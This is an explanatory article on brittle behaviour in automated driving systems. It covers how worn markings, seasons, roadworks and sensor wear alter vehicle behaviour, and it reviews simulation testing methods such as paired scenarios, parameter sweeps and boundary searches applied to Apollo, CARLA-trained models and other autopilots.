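# Brittle behaviour in automated driving systems: how worn roads, seasons and roadworks change what a vehicle does

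## What brittleness means and how roads and vehicles change

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated limits, without a person supervising. Robotaxis, driverless shuttles and some trucks run on such systems. Developers test them on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation, but the results reflect roads and vehicles as they were on the day of the test, and both change afterwards. Paint wears off, a camera mount shifts by a fraction of a degree, a hedge comes into leaf, and a contractor puts out cones. Most of these changes matter little to a human driver, and most probably matter little to an ADS. Brittleness is a large or unsafe change in driving behaviour that results from a change on the road or in the vehicle that should matter little or not at all.

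### From sensor data to steering

Engineers usually split the work of an ADS into perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns camera images, laser range measurements (lidar) and radar echoes into a description of the surroundings, such as the positions and speeds of objects, lane lines, kerbs and the colour of a signal. Prediction estimates what other road users may do over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts these into steering, braking and drive commands. These steps repeat many times a second, each time starting from where the last commands brought the vehicle.

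Many systems also use a prior map, a detailed stored map of lanes, signs and landmarks. The vehicle works out its position by matching its sensor data to the map. It also uses the map for what its sensors cannot yet detect, such as the lane layout around a bend.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) is the company's own account of such a chain. One network fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects and other features. A vision-language model handles rare scenes that need interpretation, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lanes are clear. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do, produce high-definition maps and generate trajectories. A separate onboard layer then checks the trajectories. The components also exchange learned embeddings, which are long vectors of numbers that hold more detail than a list of objects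 but that a person cannot read directly. According to Waymo, the explicit objects and road elements make the onboard check possible. The check could presumably miss an object that is absent from them.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, describe how a series of perception errors may cause prediction errors, which cause planning errors and then hazardous behaviour. They include stored maps among the inputs that can start this sequence. They also point out that "error" means something different in perception than in prediction. Engineers can compare a perception output with the true position of an object, but a prediction has no such ground truth, only a range of plausible futures that it should cover.

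### Where a small difference grows

The chain mostly responds smoothly. For example, if the car ahead is one per cent closer, the planned speed falls a little. At a few points, however, a small change in input makes the response jump.

Detection is the most familiar of these. A detector typically gives each candidate object a score, and the software keeps those above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the planner receives a cone that scores 0.51 but not one that scores 0.49. One missed frame is rarely dangerous. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that harder braking a moment later can make up for a brief lapse, but a miss that persists as the vehicle approaches an obstacle may become impossible to correct. Physical changes make persistent misses more likely because a scratched lens or a worn sign stays that way from one frame to the next. If a detector missed an object in 10% of frames and each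 miss were independent, the chance of five misses in a row would be one in 100,000. Scratches and wear make misses cluster, so the actual chance is higher.

Planning can also change abruptly, because some choices are between two distinct actions. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, analyse a vehicle merging into a priority road, which can follow a cautious policy and wait or a progress policy and go. Going is safe only if the vehicle can reach the merge point before the approaching car and then still brake behind whatever is in front. Near the limit of these conditions, a two-metre error in the approaching car's position can turn waiting into going, though the same error makes no difference far from the limit. The calculation also depends on the vehicle's acceleration and braking. If worn tyres on a wet road lengthen the braking distance but the stored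 braking function stays the same, the vehicle will switch between waiting and going at the wrong point, even with perfect perception.

A vehicle's map and sensors can also disagree. Suppose a contractor moves a lane half a metre sideways and leaves the old line faintly visible. The new markings in the live image indicate the new lane, while the stored map and the traces of old paint indicate the old one. The software needs a rule for weighing this evidence, and when the evidence is nearly balanced, a little more dirt on the new line or one missing cone can switch the position estimate or the chosen path from one lane to the other.

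### A definition, and what falls outside it

A scenario is a traffic situation unfolding over time, described by its road, objects, conditions and movements. Li and colleagues write it as a sequence of paired states, one for the tested vehicle and one for everything around it, on a fixed road layout. Let *s* and *s′* be two scenarios, and let *B(s)* and *B(s′)* be the behaviour of the ADS in each: its path, its speed, whether it stops. Let *d* measure the distance between scenarios and *D* the distance between behaviours. The system is brittle at *s* if some *s′* exists for which

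*d(s, s′) ≤ ε* and *D(B(s), B(s′)) ≥ δ*

Here *ε* is a difference too small to require different driving, and *δ* is a difference in behaviour large enough to matter, such as stopping instead of passing or moving half a metre sideways.

The hard part of the formula is choosing the distance *d*, which has to reflect what matters for driving. Counting changed pixels doesn't do this, because a cloud crossing the sun changes far more of them than a child stepping off the kerb 60 metres away. Li and colleagues offer one way to compare test cases, treating two as logically equivalent if they allow exactly the same set of safe control policies. In one of their merge tests, the research system LMDrive merged ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When the testers added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass. The second car removed no safe option,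 since a vehicle that can merge ahead of the first car can also merge ahead of the second. Waiting harmed nobody, but it failed their test of robustness, which is that small changes to a scene should have proportionately small effects.

Safe, correct driving also includes abrupt changes in behaviour. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h when a light turns amber needs about 39 metres to stop, assuming it takes half a second to respond and brakes at 3 m/s². At 40 metres from the line it should stop. At 38 metres it should carry on, and it will cross the line in under three seconds. This reversal over two metres is not a fault, because the set of safe options changes between those distances. The amber-light case therefore meets the inequality on *D* but not the condition on *ε*.

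Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, build this distinction into a simulation method. They narrow a gap between two parked cars step by step and label each width passable or blocked from its measured geometry, so that stopping counts as correct if the gap is blocked and as a failure if it is passable. The limit is partly a convention, because their car is 1.84 metres wide but allowances for mirrors and clearance raise the minimum gap to 2.30 metres. A gap of 2.07 metres therefore counts as blocked although the bodywork would fit. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes a search for pairs of nearby vehicle states, one in which the driving model succeeds and one in which it fails. Any system with limits will yield such pairs, so after a search that looks only for a change of outcome, someone still has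 to judge whether the change occurs where it should.

Random variation can also look like brittleness. When Bulat and colleagues ran the same variant five times with the same random seed, they got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2 (the score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and violations). The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the simulator's physics diverged. If the team had changed a roadside object between two single runs, they might have wrongly attributed the difference to the object. *B(s)* is therefore better treated as a spread of behaviours over repeated runs, and the difference in behaviour between *s* and *s′* has to be clearly larger than the spread within each. This is even harder to establish on a real road, where nobody can repeat a drive exactly.

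Consistently poor driving in harsh conditions is a different problem from brittleness. Li and colleagues report "overall failures", in which a system could not handle a traffic pattern at any of the tested distances. Such a system may be dangerous, but because it fails consistently, its operator can keep it away from that pattern, just as an operator can keep a vehicle out of dense fog. Brittle failures are harder to avoid because they occur in situations similar to ones the system handles well. They also found systems that passed a demanding version of a merge or lane change and then failed an easier one, which undermines the usual practice of testing the worst case and inferring that the system can handle easier ones.

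### Design domain, deployment and safety case

Developers state the limits of an ADS as an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they designed the system to operate. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) expresses the definition from the SAE J3016 standard in logic. That definition covers environment, geography, time of day, traffic and road characteristics. An ODD specification becomes a list of statements about attributes that must all hold, such as "the road is a motorway", "no pedestrians are present" and "the speed is below 60 km/h". ODD monitoring then means evaluating whether the list as a whole is true or false for the present time and place.

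The target operational domain (TOD) describes the actual place and period of deployment, including how often each condition occurs there. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2023), HORIBA MIRA's framework for low-speed automated vehicles, commissioned by the UK Department for Transport, distinguishes the TOD from the operational design domain (ODD), which describes the conditions the vehicle is designed to handle. The ODD must cover at least the TOD, and somebody must confirm that the TOD still matches the real world. The framework ties the TOD to named routes or areas because even "subtle differences" from a generic layout, such as an object that blocks a line of sight, could significantly affect the vehicle's behaviour. Tests in Greenwich and Coventry would not justify approval for a route in Milton Keynes that the vehicle had never driven. This argument about place also applies to time,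 because a route may change as much between June and November as two similar streets differ from each other.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system met in training or testing and those it meets now. Brittleness describes how the system responds to the new conditions, and a shift does not always cause brittle behaviour. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) compares vision-based driving policies as one, two and then three factors of the environment change. For a lightweight policy, accuracy fell from 100% with no change to 63%, 56% and 49%. A policy that used features from a large pretrained model stayed between 87% and 90% throughout. The size of a shift therefore does not reliably predict its effect unless the system is also known. These figures are averages, so a drop could reflect a few abrupt failures or a general decline.

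A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Under HORIBA MIRA's proposed scheme, the manufacturer submits a report on the system and the operator submits one on the deployment. The reports contain evidence about the vehicle and its operation, safety analysis, test results and safety management, and an argument for why this is enough. That argument depends on assumptions about the road and the vehicle, and those responsible for the argument have to keep these assumptions true after approval.

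### Wear, seasons and roadworks

How early someone could notice that an assumption no longer holds depends partly on the source of the change. The comparison below is qualitative; actual rates of change depend on traffic, climate and materials.

| Source | Speed | Extent | Reversibility | Who tends to know first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road wear: markings, signs, surface | Months to years, though a snowplough can scrape a line in one night | Whole network, unevenly; worst where tyres cross the paint | Only through repainting, replacement or resurfacing | The road authority at its next inspection, or a fleet that passes daily |
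| Vehicle wear: sensors, mounts, tyres, brakes | Weeks to years; a knock acts at once | One vehicle, or many of the same age | Cleaning, recalibration or repair | The operator's workshop, if it checks |
| Seasonal effects: foliage, low sun, leaves, snow, standing water | Minutes for glare, hours for snow and water, weeks for foliage | A whole region at once | Reverses unaided and returns, never quite identically | Everyone in outline, from calendar and forecast; nobody for a particular bend |
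| Roadworks | Overnight, and again at each phase | A few metres to several kilometres | Usually temporary, but the final layout may be new | The contractor and the road authority, before work begins |

Wear is the hardest change to detect by comparing one day with the next, because the road never looks different from the day before. As markings and signs wear, they lose retroreflectivity, the amount of headlamp light they return towards the vehicle, so a line that looks sound by day can be nearly invisible at night. Wear in the vehicle itself affects how it drives on every road it uses. If a forward sensor turns by half a degree, an object 50 metres ahead appears about 44 centimetres to one side, which may be enough to put a parked car in the wrong lane. Repairs, such as repainting a line or recalibrating a camera, also change the system's conditions, and they do so abruptly, creating a state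 that its recent driving record does not cover.

Software can predict some seasonal conditions, such as the sun's position for any date and street, but not others, such as whether wet leaves will cover a particular stop line. Because a whole fleet meets the same season at once, a weakness can appear in many vehicles within days. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, seasonal shifts mattered when they brought large changes in texture and light, as between autumn and spring, while moderate rain or snowfall alone did little harm. Darkness and dense, unfamiliar scenes were bigger problems.

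Roadworks appear abruptly and are often a large change. A system that fails when traffic runs on the wrong side of the road may simply lack the ability to handle that scenario. Its failure is brittle when a small variation within the roadworks causes it, such as one cone out of line, an old arrow that the crew only half removed, or the same closure laid out by another crew. Ordinary test programmes may include few of these variations. Li and colleagues list clear road markings and the absence of temporary construction sites among the nominal conditions for testing, so a pass under those conditions is no evidence of how a system handles worn paint or cones.

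With roadworks, at least, someone knows in advance. CEDR, the association of European national road directors, considers that road authorities currently help automated driving most by providing advance information about conditions beyond the range of the vehicle's sensors, but that information may not arrive or may be wrong. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from a consortium that writes guidelines for vehicle electronics and software, notes that the bodies responsible for providing, maintaining and signing roads are different from those that build the vehicle. Each makes assumptions about the others' work, and no single organisation is responsible for checking that those assumptions hold. For example, a road authority may schedule repainting by what human drivers need while a manufacturer assumes that the paint will stay bright enough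 for its camera, though neither is at fault by its own standard.

### A shuttle inside its design domain

An invented case shows how little the ODD may reveal. An operator runs a shuttle on a fixed loop between a railway station and a hospital. The ODD requires a speed limit of 30 km/h or less, daylight, no more than light rain, no snow on the road and lane markings present. On one stretch, a painted line separates the traffic lane from a cycle track to its right, and the kerb lies beyond the track. The developers gave live lane detection priority over the prior map, which is sensible because the town sometimes moves its lanes.

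During acceptance tests in June, the detector scores the line between the lane and the cycle track at 0.8, against a threshold of 0.5. By November, tyres have thinned the paint. On a cloudy Tuesday the score is 0.53 and the shuttle drives normally. On Wednesday, with a low sun over a damp road, the score stays at 0.48 for several seconds and the planner uses the kerb as the edge of the lane. The shuttle is 2.1 metres wide and the lane 3.2 metres, so it normally has 55 centimetres on each side when centred. The cycle track is 1.5 metres wide, so centring between the wrong edges moves the shuttle 75 centimetres to the right, and its right side overhangs the cycle track by 20 centimetres.

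On both Tuesday and Wednesday, it was daylight, the rain had stopped and the markings were present, so every statement in the specification was true. A monitor that checks those statements would return "true" on both days. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a specification that omits an attribute allows all values of it. By omitting paint contrast and sun angle, the operator has in effect declared the shuttle fit for any contrast and any sun angle, although nobody intended or tested this. The operator could add a minimum contrast if the shuttle can measure it, but the specification would still omit sun angle, wet leaves on the line and the film of dirt on the shuttle's camera.

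## Simulation tests that change one thing in a scenario

In a simulator, the shuttle's operator could repeat that Wednesday's drive in November on the same stretch, with fresh paint and the same low sun, which would be impossible on the real road. Simulated driving tests are usually closed-loop, meaning the system's actions change what it meets next. If the vehicle brakes late, for example, the next images show the obstacle closer. Researchers have used such tests to study small changes in two ways. In a paired test, they run the same route with and without one change. In a parameter sweep, they change one quantity, such as the distance to another car, in small steps and record the result each time.

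### How a paired test works

To build a pair of scenarios, a tester chooses a stretch of simulated road and sets where the tested vehicle starts and finishes, where other vehicles appear and where they are heading. The tester then copies the scenario and changes one element, such as replacing a parked car that blocks the lane with a stack of hay bales. The same driving model drives each version several times. If it fails both, it probably can't handle the underlying manoeuvre. If it passes the original but fails the altered copy, the change is the likely cause, since the road and the planned traffic were the same.

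Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built 100 such pairs in CARLA, an open-source simulator that is standard in academic driving research. Their worry was that existing CARLA benchmarks reuse the obstacles and traffic situations that the models met in training, so a high score may reflect memory. The new routes average 219 metres, short enough that a failure usually has one obvious cause. The altered routes fall into 17 classes, which the team groups into four categories:

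- **Lateral:** the vehicle must steer around something unfamiliar, such as a car parked at an odd angle or roadworks with some signs or cones missing.
- **Longitudinal:** it must slow or stop for something that looks different from the training examples, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, a stop sign partly under snow, or a car that brakes without brake lights.
- **Behaviour:** it must do something that the usual training data rarely show, such as waiting at a road blocked from edge to edge.
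- **Robustness:** an object appears that calls for no reaction at all, such as roadworks in an adjacent lane.

The team ran seven learned models with three random seeds each. TCP and SimLingo drive from a single front camera, while UniAD, Orion and HiP-AD use six cameras. TransFuser++ combines camera and lidar. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so its failures cannot come from missed detections. The eighth entry, PDMLite-F2D, also receives true positions but follows hand-written rules. The success rate below is the share of routes completed without a violation.

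| Model | Success, familiar routes | Success, altered routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

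The main result is an average drop of 22.8% in success, the mean of the seven relative changes. Average success fell by 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%.

The rule-based expert's performance barely dropped, so the learned models did not fail because the altered routes were impossible. This is weak evidence that rules generalise better than learning, because the team extended the expert's rules to cover these scenarios. The comparison with PlanT is more informative, because both systems receive perfect object positions. PlanT still lost almost a third of its successes, so better cameras would not have helped it.

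A net drop can also combine changes in both directions. PlanT's fall of 27 points means that, on average, at least 27 in every 100 altered runs failed where the original run had succeeded. The number was higher if any altered runs succeeded where the original had failed. A study of brittleness would benefit from counting the reversals in each direction, because an unexplained success also suggests that the change affected the driving.

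### Where the drops came from

For each category, Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the driving score introduced earlier (*DS*) with the success rate (*SR*) as a harmonic mean:

*H = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)*

This stays low if either score is low. The table gives *H* on the altered routes, rounded to whole numbers, with the relative change from the familiar routes in brackets.

| Model | Robustness | Longitudinal | Lateral | Behaviour |
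|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 43 (+4%) | 31 (−10%) | 6 (−1%) | 22 (−31%) |
| UniAD | 66 (−5%) | 26 (+5%) | 13 (+84%) | 18 (−68%) |
| Orion | 66 (−8%) | 53 (−10%) | 34 (+48%) | 35 (−34%) |
| HiP-AD | 82 (+4%) | 71 (−6%) | 41 (−27%) | 43 (−47%) |
| SimLingo | 87 (−6%) | 71 (−9%) | 46 (−32%) | 31 (−64%) |
| TransFuser++ | 94 (−2%) | 77 (−8%) | 40 (−31%) | 47 (−44%) |
| PlanT 2.0 | 83 (−14%) | 87 (−6%) | 36 (−44%) | 37 (−60%) |

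UniAD's score on lateral routes rose by 84%, but from a starting point of only about 7 out of 100. Relative changes mean little for a model that mostly fails, and the authors restrict their closer analysis to the last four models in the table.

For those four models, behaviour scenarios caused the largest average drop, 53.6%. In the most extreme class, a wall stood across the road, usually printed with a photograph of a road. All four models scored close to 100 without the wall and zero with it, including TransFuser++, whose lidar measures distance and should not be affected by the picture. When pedestrians walked in the lane, SimLingo collided in 87% of cases. But the familiar version of each of these scenarios is an empty road, so the drop compares ordinary lane-following with a new and harder task. Under the previous section's definition, most of these failures show a missing ability rather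 than brittleness, since a wall across the road should change what a vehicle does.

The lateral results are closer to everyday changes on roads. Standard CARLA roadworks have a large warning sign and cones. When the team removed the sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to zero. When the team removed the cones but kept the sign, PlanT's score fell from 100 to zero. SimLingo's score fell only from 76 to 56. In each case something still blocked the lane. The models had apparently learned to change lane in response to particular objects rather than to whether the space ahead was free. On real sites, cones get knocked over and crews forget signs, but the recall filings covered in a later section are better evidence of how deployed vehicles behave there.

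Changes to things that a vehicle must stop for had a milder effect, with an average drop of 7.2%. Snow, stickers or other faults on a stop sign did not affect three of the four models, but SimLingo's stop violations rose from 6% of scenarios to 33%, mostly where the sign had the heaviest covering. SimLingo still reacted to the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalised, so in a pass/fail table alone it would have looked like it had missed the sign.

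### Roadworks in the next lane

The robustness category fits the definition of brittleness best, because the vehicle should drive the same way with or without the change. The team added roadworks beside the road or in the opposite lane, a crowd on the pavement, a mailbox on the centreline that left the vehicle room to pass, and a picture of a running child on a bus stop.

Most models' scores changed little when distractions were added. The four stronger models scored only about 4% lower on average, and HiP-AD scored slightly better with the distractions than without them. That small gain is probably noise, because each class has an average of six pairs, each run three times.

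The scores don't reflect everything that happened, though. When roadworks stood to the right of the road, PlanT carried out a full evasive manoeuvre, as if they were in its path. It did the same for the single mailbox. SimLingo slowed and prepared to cross into the lane on its left, then usually carried on. Both models drove about 10% slower on average in these scenarios. A needless swerve does not lower the score if the next lane is empty. The behavioural difference *D* in the earlier formula was large while the score hardly changed, so a tester looking for brittleness should compare the paths and speeds of the two runs as well as their outcomes.

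The training data may explain this behaviour. In the standard CARLA scenarios, roadworks block the lane and pedestrians appear only when the vehicle will soon have to respond to them, so a model that reacts to every cone or pedestrian does well in training. Real cities contain many cones and pedestrians that require no action. A model trained on real driving is therefore less likely to learn this shortcut, though it may learn others from its own data.

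Newer models score higher on older CARLA tests. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network to SimLingo that decides, for each frame, whether the model should generate a verbal description before it chooses an action. Success on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 routes, rose from 67.3% to 76.2%. This does not imply a similar gain on altered routes. SimLingo and TransFuser++ have the same Bench2Drive success rate in *BLUE*'s comparison, but SimLingo lost 31% of its successes under the changes described above, while TransFuser++ lost 22%. HiP-AD has a higher Bench2Drive score than either but a lower combined score on the altered routes.

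### Moving one car in small steps

A paired test compares two points and gives no information about the space between them. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, explored that space for four open-source autopilots: Apollo 8.0, Autoware.universe 1.0, and the autopilots that come with the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. The results describe those releases and are now mostly of historical interest as an assessment of the products, but they are still useful for showing how failures can be distributed.

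The researchers gave the autopilots the positions and speeds of other vehicles without camera or lidar processing, so the failures arose after the perception stage. They first calculated how much room the vehicle needed. Then they moved the surrounding cars in steps of 40 metres, with finer steps, mostly of 5 metres, where the autopilot switched between waiting and going.

One of their Apollo lane-change tests shows the method. The tested vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) behind another car and may move into the outer lane. It needs to cover 13.5 metres to get there. A car is approaching from behind in the outer lane, where the speed limit is 80 km/h, and another car is ahead. Let *x_a* and *x_f* be the distances of the approaching car and the car ahead from the point where the tested vehicle enters the lane. With *v_e* for its speed, *x_e* for the 13.5 metres, *v_l* for the speed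 limit and *B(v)* for the distance needed to stop from speed *v*, a lane change is safe even in the worst case if

*x_a ≥ v_l × (x_e / v_e) + B(v_l)* and *x_f ≥ B(v_e)*

The lane change takes 1.35 seconds. In that time a car at 80 km/h covers 30 metres, and it needs a further 59.6 metres to stop, so *x_a* should be at least 89.6 metres. The tested vehicle needs about 17 metres to stop behind the car ahead. At shorter distances a lane change may still work if the approaching driver slows early, but staying in lane does not depend on the driver doing so.

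Now hold the car ahead at 50 metres, which is ample, and move only the approaching car:

| Distance of approaching car | Verdict code | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 40–55 m | CS (safe caution) | Apollo stayed in its lane |
| 60 m | Aa (accident) | The approaching car hit it |
| 65–70 m | PS (safe progress) | It changed lane safely |
| 75–80 m | Fsw (software failure) | The autopilot's software failed |
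| 85–100 m | CS | It stayed in its lane |
| 110 m | Blk (blocking) | It stopped partway and blocked the approaching car |
| 115–320 m | PS | It changed lane safely |

The crash at 60 metres is the easiest to understand, because Apollo switched from waiting to going at a slightly too short distance. The software failures at 75 and 80 metres are stranger, because Apollo had managed the lane change with less room and the results were safe again with more. The blockage at 110 metres lies beyond the calculated limit, where a safe lane change was certainly possible. The testers only ran the listed distances, so the exact points where the results change are uncertain by a few metres.

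Changing the distance to the car ahead produces similar reversals. With the approaching car at 60 metres, Apollo stayed in its lane when the car ahead was at 35 metres, crashed at 40 to 55, changed lane safely at 60 to 70, and crashed again at 75 and beyond.

Some bands were very narrow. When Apollo merged from a standstill with at least 90 metres clear ahead, it waited for a car 85 metres away, drove into the side of one at 90 metres, and merged safely in front of one at 95. A distance chosen at random between 0 and 320 metres would have less than a 1 in 32 chance of falling in the crash band. A later section covers how this affects statistical claims.

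### Why the hardest case does not cover the easier ones

Engineers often test a system at its limit and assume that it can handle anything easier. For many kinds of equipment this is sound. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 30. In driving, the corresponding argument goes through the set of safe options. If the approaching car is 75 metres away and not 65, and moves in the same way, every safe plan for 65 metres is still safe and there may be additional ones:

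*safe plans at 65 m ⊆ safe plans at 75 m*

The argument shows that a safe plan exists at 75 metres, but not that the autopilot will choose it. Apollo had an adequate plan at 65 metres and used a different one at 75. Inferring success in an easier case from success in a harder one therefore requires an assumption about how the software chooses. The researchers call this assumption rationality, meaning that an autopilot that succeeds in one case also succeeds in every less demanding one.

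Some of the reversals may have happened because the other cars reacted. In the 2024 tests, those cars could run autopilots too. When merging at 15 m/s, Apollo merged safely if the approaching car started 65 to 80 metres away (for most positions of the car ahead), waited if it started at 90 to 150 metres, and merged again from 160. According to Li and colleagues, the nearer car had too little time to steer around Apollo within its lane, so it stopped and let Apollo in, while the car that started farther away had time to move sideways and pass first. The extra distance did not make this case easier, because it also changed what the other car did. The same could be true of the crashes with more room ahead, since the approaching car then had more open road as well.

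For a tester, a pass at the shortest distance is not enough, whether the inconsistency lies in the autopilot or in its interaction with other traffic. The distinction matters more to a developer, who can repair an inconsistent planner but cannot make other drivers respond in proportion to a few extra metres.

In the 2025 follow-up, Li and colleagues defined a test case by the complete movement of the other cars, which removes this ambiguity from the definition. They also added four autopilots that use learned end-to-end models (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive), bringing the total to eight. Five of the eight broke the rationality assumption in at least one way. In 3.9% of its lane-change tests, Apollo failed on safety in a case easier than one it had already passed. The four learned systems did the same in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in the affected scenarios. Apollo also waited unnecessarily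 in 12.7% of merge tests. Autoware and the CARLA and LGSVL autopilots did not break the assumption, though they had many other failures.

Failures at the switch between waiting and going were far more common. At intersections with yield signs, seven of the autopilots failed in 47.5% to 71.5% of tests, and LMDrive failed in all of them. The tests concentrate on borderline situations, and two vehicles being within the same 24-metre zone at once can count as a violation, so these figures are not crash rates. A system that fails half the tests could still meet such situations only rarely on the road.

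The follow-up also found that how a vehicle reached a situation can affect the result. In one run, the CARLA autopilot started at 5 m/s, 11.05 metres before an intersection, with another car 27.6 metres away, and crossed safely. When it had travelled 2.7 metres in that run, its speed was 6.3 m/s and the other car was 20.75 metres away. When the researchers started a new run from those positions and speeds, the autopilot accelerated less and collided. In the first run, the car was already accelerating at that point.

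All eight autopilots had this kind of inconsistency when accelerating, and seven had it when braking. For example, Apollo needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and has 20.4 metres left when it slows to 15 m/s. If it starts braking at 15 m/s, it needs 31.7 metres. Part of this difference is ordinary mechanics, since a car that is already braking hard stops sooner than one that has just started to brake. It still matters for testing, because a developer who recreates a dangerous moment from a road recording and starts the simulation just before it may see the vehicle drive differently than if it had driven up to that point.

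### Searching for the edge directly

Sweeps require many simulations when many quantities can vary. Ten values for each of six quantities give a million combinations. A boundary search avoids simulating most of them by looking for two similar scenarios with opposite outcomes.

To search over one quantity, such as distance, the tester takes a value at which the vehicle waits and one at which it goes, runs the midpoint, and keeps the half in which the outcome still changes. If the two distances start 80 metres apart, four runs locate the boundary to within 5 metres. When there are many quantities, the search makes small random changes to pairs of scenarios and keeps the pairs whose members are close together but produce different outcomes. DeepJanus, a test generator that Riccio and Tonella published in 2020, uses an evolutionary search of this kind and also favours pairs unlike those it has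 already found. The boundary-state search mentioned in the previous section applies the same idea to vehicle states.

Rewarding variety matters because an automated search can find the same failure many times. Li and colleagues give the example of DoppelTest, another test generator, which produced 330 scenarios with 52 accidents. Forty-eight of the accidents differed from four basic cases only in objects that should not have affected the driving, so counting each accident as a separate defect would give 52 defects instead of four.

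A boundary search can also miss failures altogether. In the Apollo lane change above, a search starting from 50 metres (stayed in lane) and 130 metres (changed safely) first tests 90 metres. Apollo stayed in its lane there, so the search moves to 110 metres and finds the blockage. It never tests 60, 75 or 80 metres, where the accident and the software failures occurred. Repeated halving is reliable only when there is one boundary, and this autopilot had several. A coarse sweep before the search and several searches from different starting points both reduce the risk, but even together they can still miss a sufficiently narrow band of failures.

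Testers can create some useful pairs of scenarios without a search, because the two scenarios should obviously lead to the same driving. For example, they can rotate a whole traffic situation on the map while keeping every distance and speed the same. Li and colleagues report that autopilots have passed a test in one orientation and failed it in another. This kind of test takes little effort, and testers don't have to decide what the correct behaviour is, because the vehicle should do the same thing facing east as it does facing north.

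### Running the same scenario again

The random variation described in the previous section can mislead all these methods. Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same software. Suppose a model fails a certain route in 20% of runs, regardless of whether a cone stands beside the road. If the tester runs the route once with the cone and once without it, the two results will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and in half of those cases the cone will look harmful.

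Randomness enters the simulations in several places. Apollo and Autoware run their modules in parallel, and small differences in timing change which data the planner has when it decides. The CARLA and LGSVL autopilots draw some of their settings at random. For the 2024 sweeps, Li and colleagues forced Autoware's modules to run in a fixed order, switched off Apollo's multithreading, and fixed the random settings of the other two. This made the results repeatable, but they acknowledge that the restricted version of Autoware shows only one of the behaviours that the normal software could produce. Timing varies in a vehicle on the road, so a scenario that passes with the modules in the fixed order could fail with them in another.

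Fixing the random seed may not be enough, as the diverging runs of Bulat and colleagues showed, so testers still need to repeat both versions. The number of repeats needed depends on the claim. Suppose a tester runs each version three times, and the altered one fails every time while the original always passes. If the change had no effect and three of the six runs were going to fail anyway, all three failures would fall in the altered version by chance one time in 20. With five runs of each version and five failures, this would happen one time in 252. Three seeds, as in the paired benchmark, are reasonable for an average over 100 pairs but rather few for a claim about one route.

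Ling and colleagues used about 2,000 hours of GPU time on repeats of this kind, running SimLingo on the Bench2Drive routes with and without its language output. They used statistical tests to separate real effects from noise. The language output improved driving on 14.5% of routes, worsened it on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. Comparing the two average success rates would have hidden most of this, because gains on some routes cancel losses on others. SimLingo's overall success rate also varied by about 2 percentage points between seeds, or almost five of the 220 routes, so testers would miss the effect of a roadside change on only two or three routes unless they examined the routes individually.

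### From research models to deployed fleets

The failure rates in these studies don't apply to robotaxis. Most of the models learned to drive from a limited set of simulated streets and objects, while commercial systems learn from large amounts of real driving and usually combine several kinds of sensor. They may also have safeguards such as the separate trajectory check that Waymo describes. TransFuser++ failed when it faced a wall with a road printed on it, even though the model has lidar, but a vehicle whose braking responds directly to a solid lidar return might not.

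Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation and argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world. "Necessary" seems too strong for a system trained elsewhere. A model trained only on real camera images might fail in CARLA because the rendered images differ from its training data, yet still drive well on real roads. The claim is more convincing for a model trained in CARLA. If a missing cone makes it fail in the simulator, there is little reason to trust it on real roads.

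More realistic images remove some of this difficulty. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt recorded streets as three-dimensional scenes that a simulator can show from new viewpoints. Three driving models predicted paths from the rebuilt images about as accurately as from the original recordings. But when a model controlled the vehicle, small errors accumulated. UniAD completed only 39.4% of a route on average, even though no unusual obstacles had been added.

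The images are also reliable only near the path that the recording vehicle took. When Lin and colleagues generate training data, they discard simulated drives that stray too far from that path. This is a problem for tests of brittleness, because if a cone makes the vehicle swerve into the next lane, it leaves the recorded path and the images become less reliable in the run that the tester wants to examine.

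The evidence against certain assumptions does carry over. A model can do well on familiar routes but fail when a sign disappears, and an autopilot can pass a demanding case but fail an easier one. One counterexample is enough to show that a good average or a worst-case pass does not guarantee success in the cases in between, so a company that relies on either has to provide evidence that its own system behaves more consistently. The company can run the same tests on its own software, with the map, sensors and fallback functions its vehicles use. Regulators and outside researchers generally can't unless the company gives them access.

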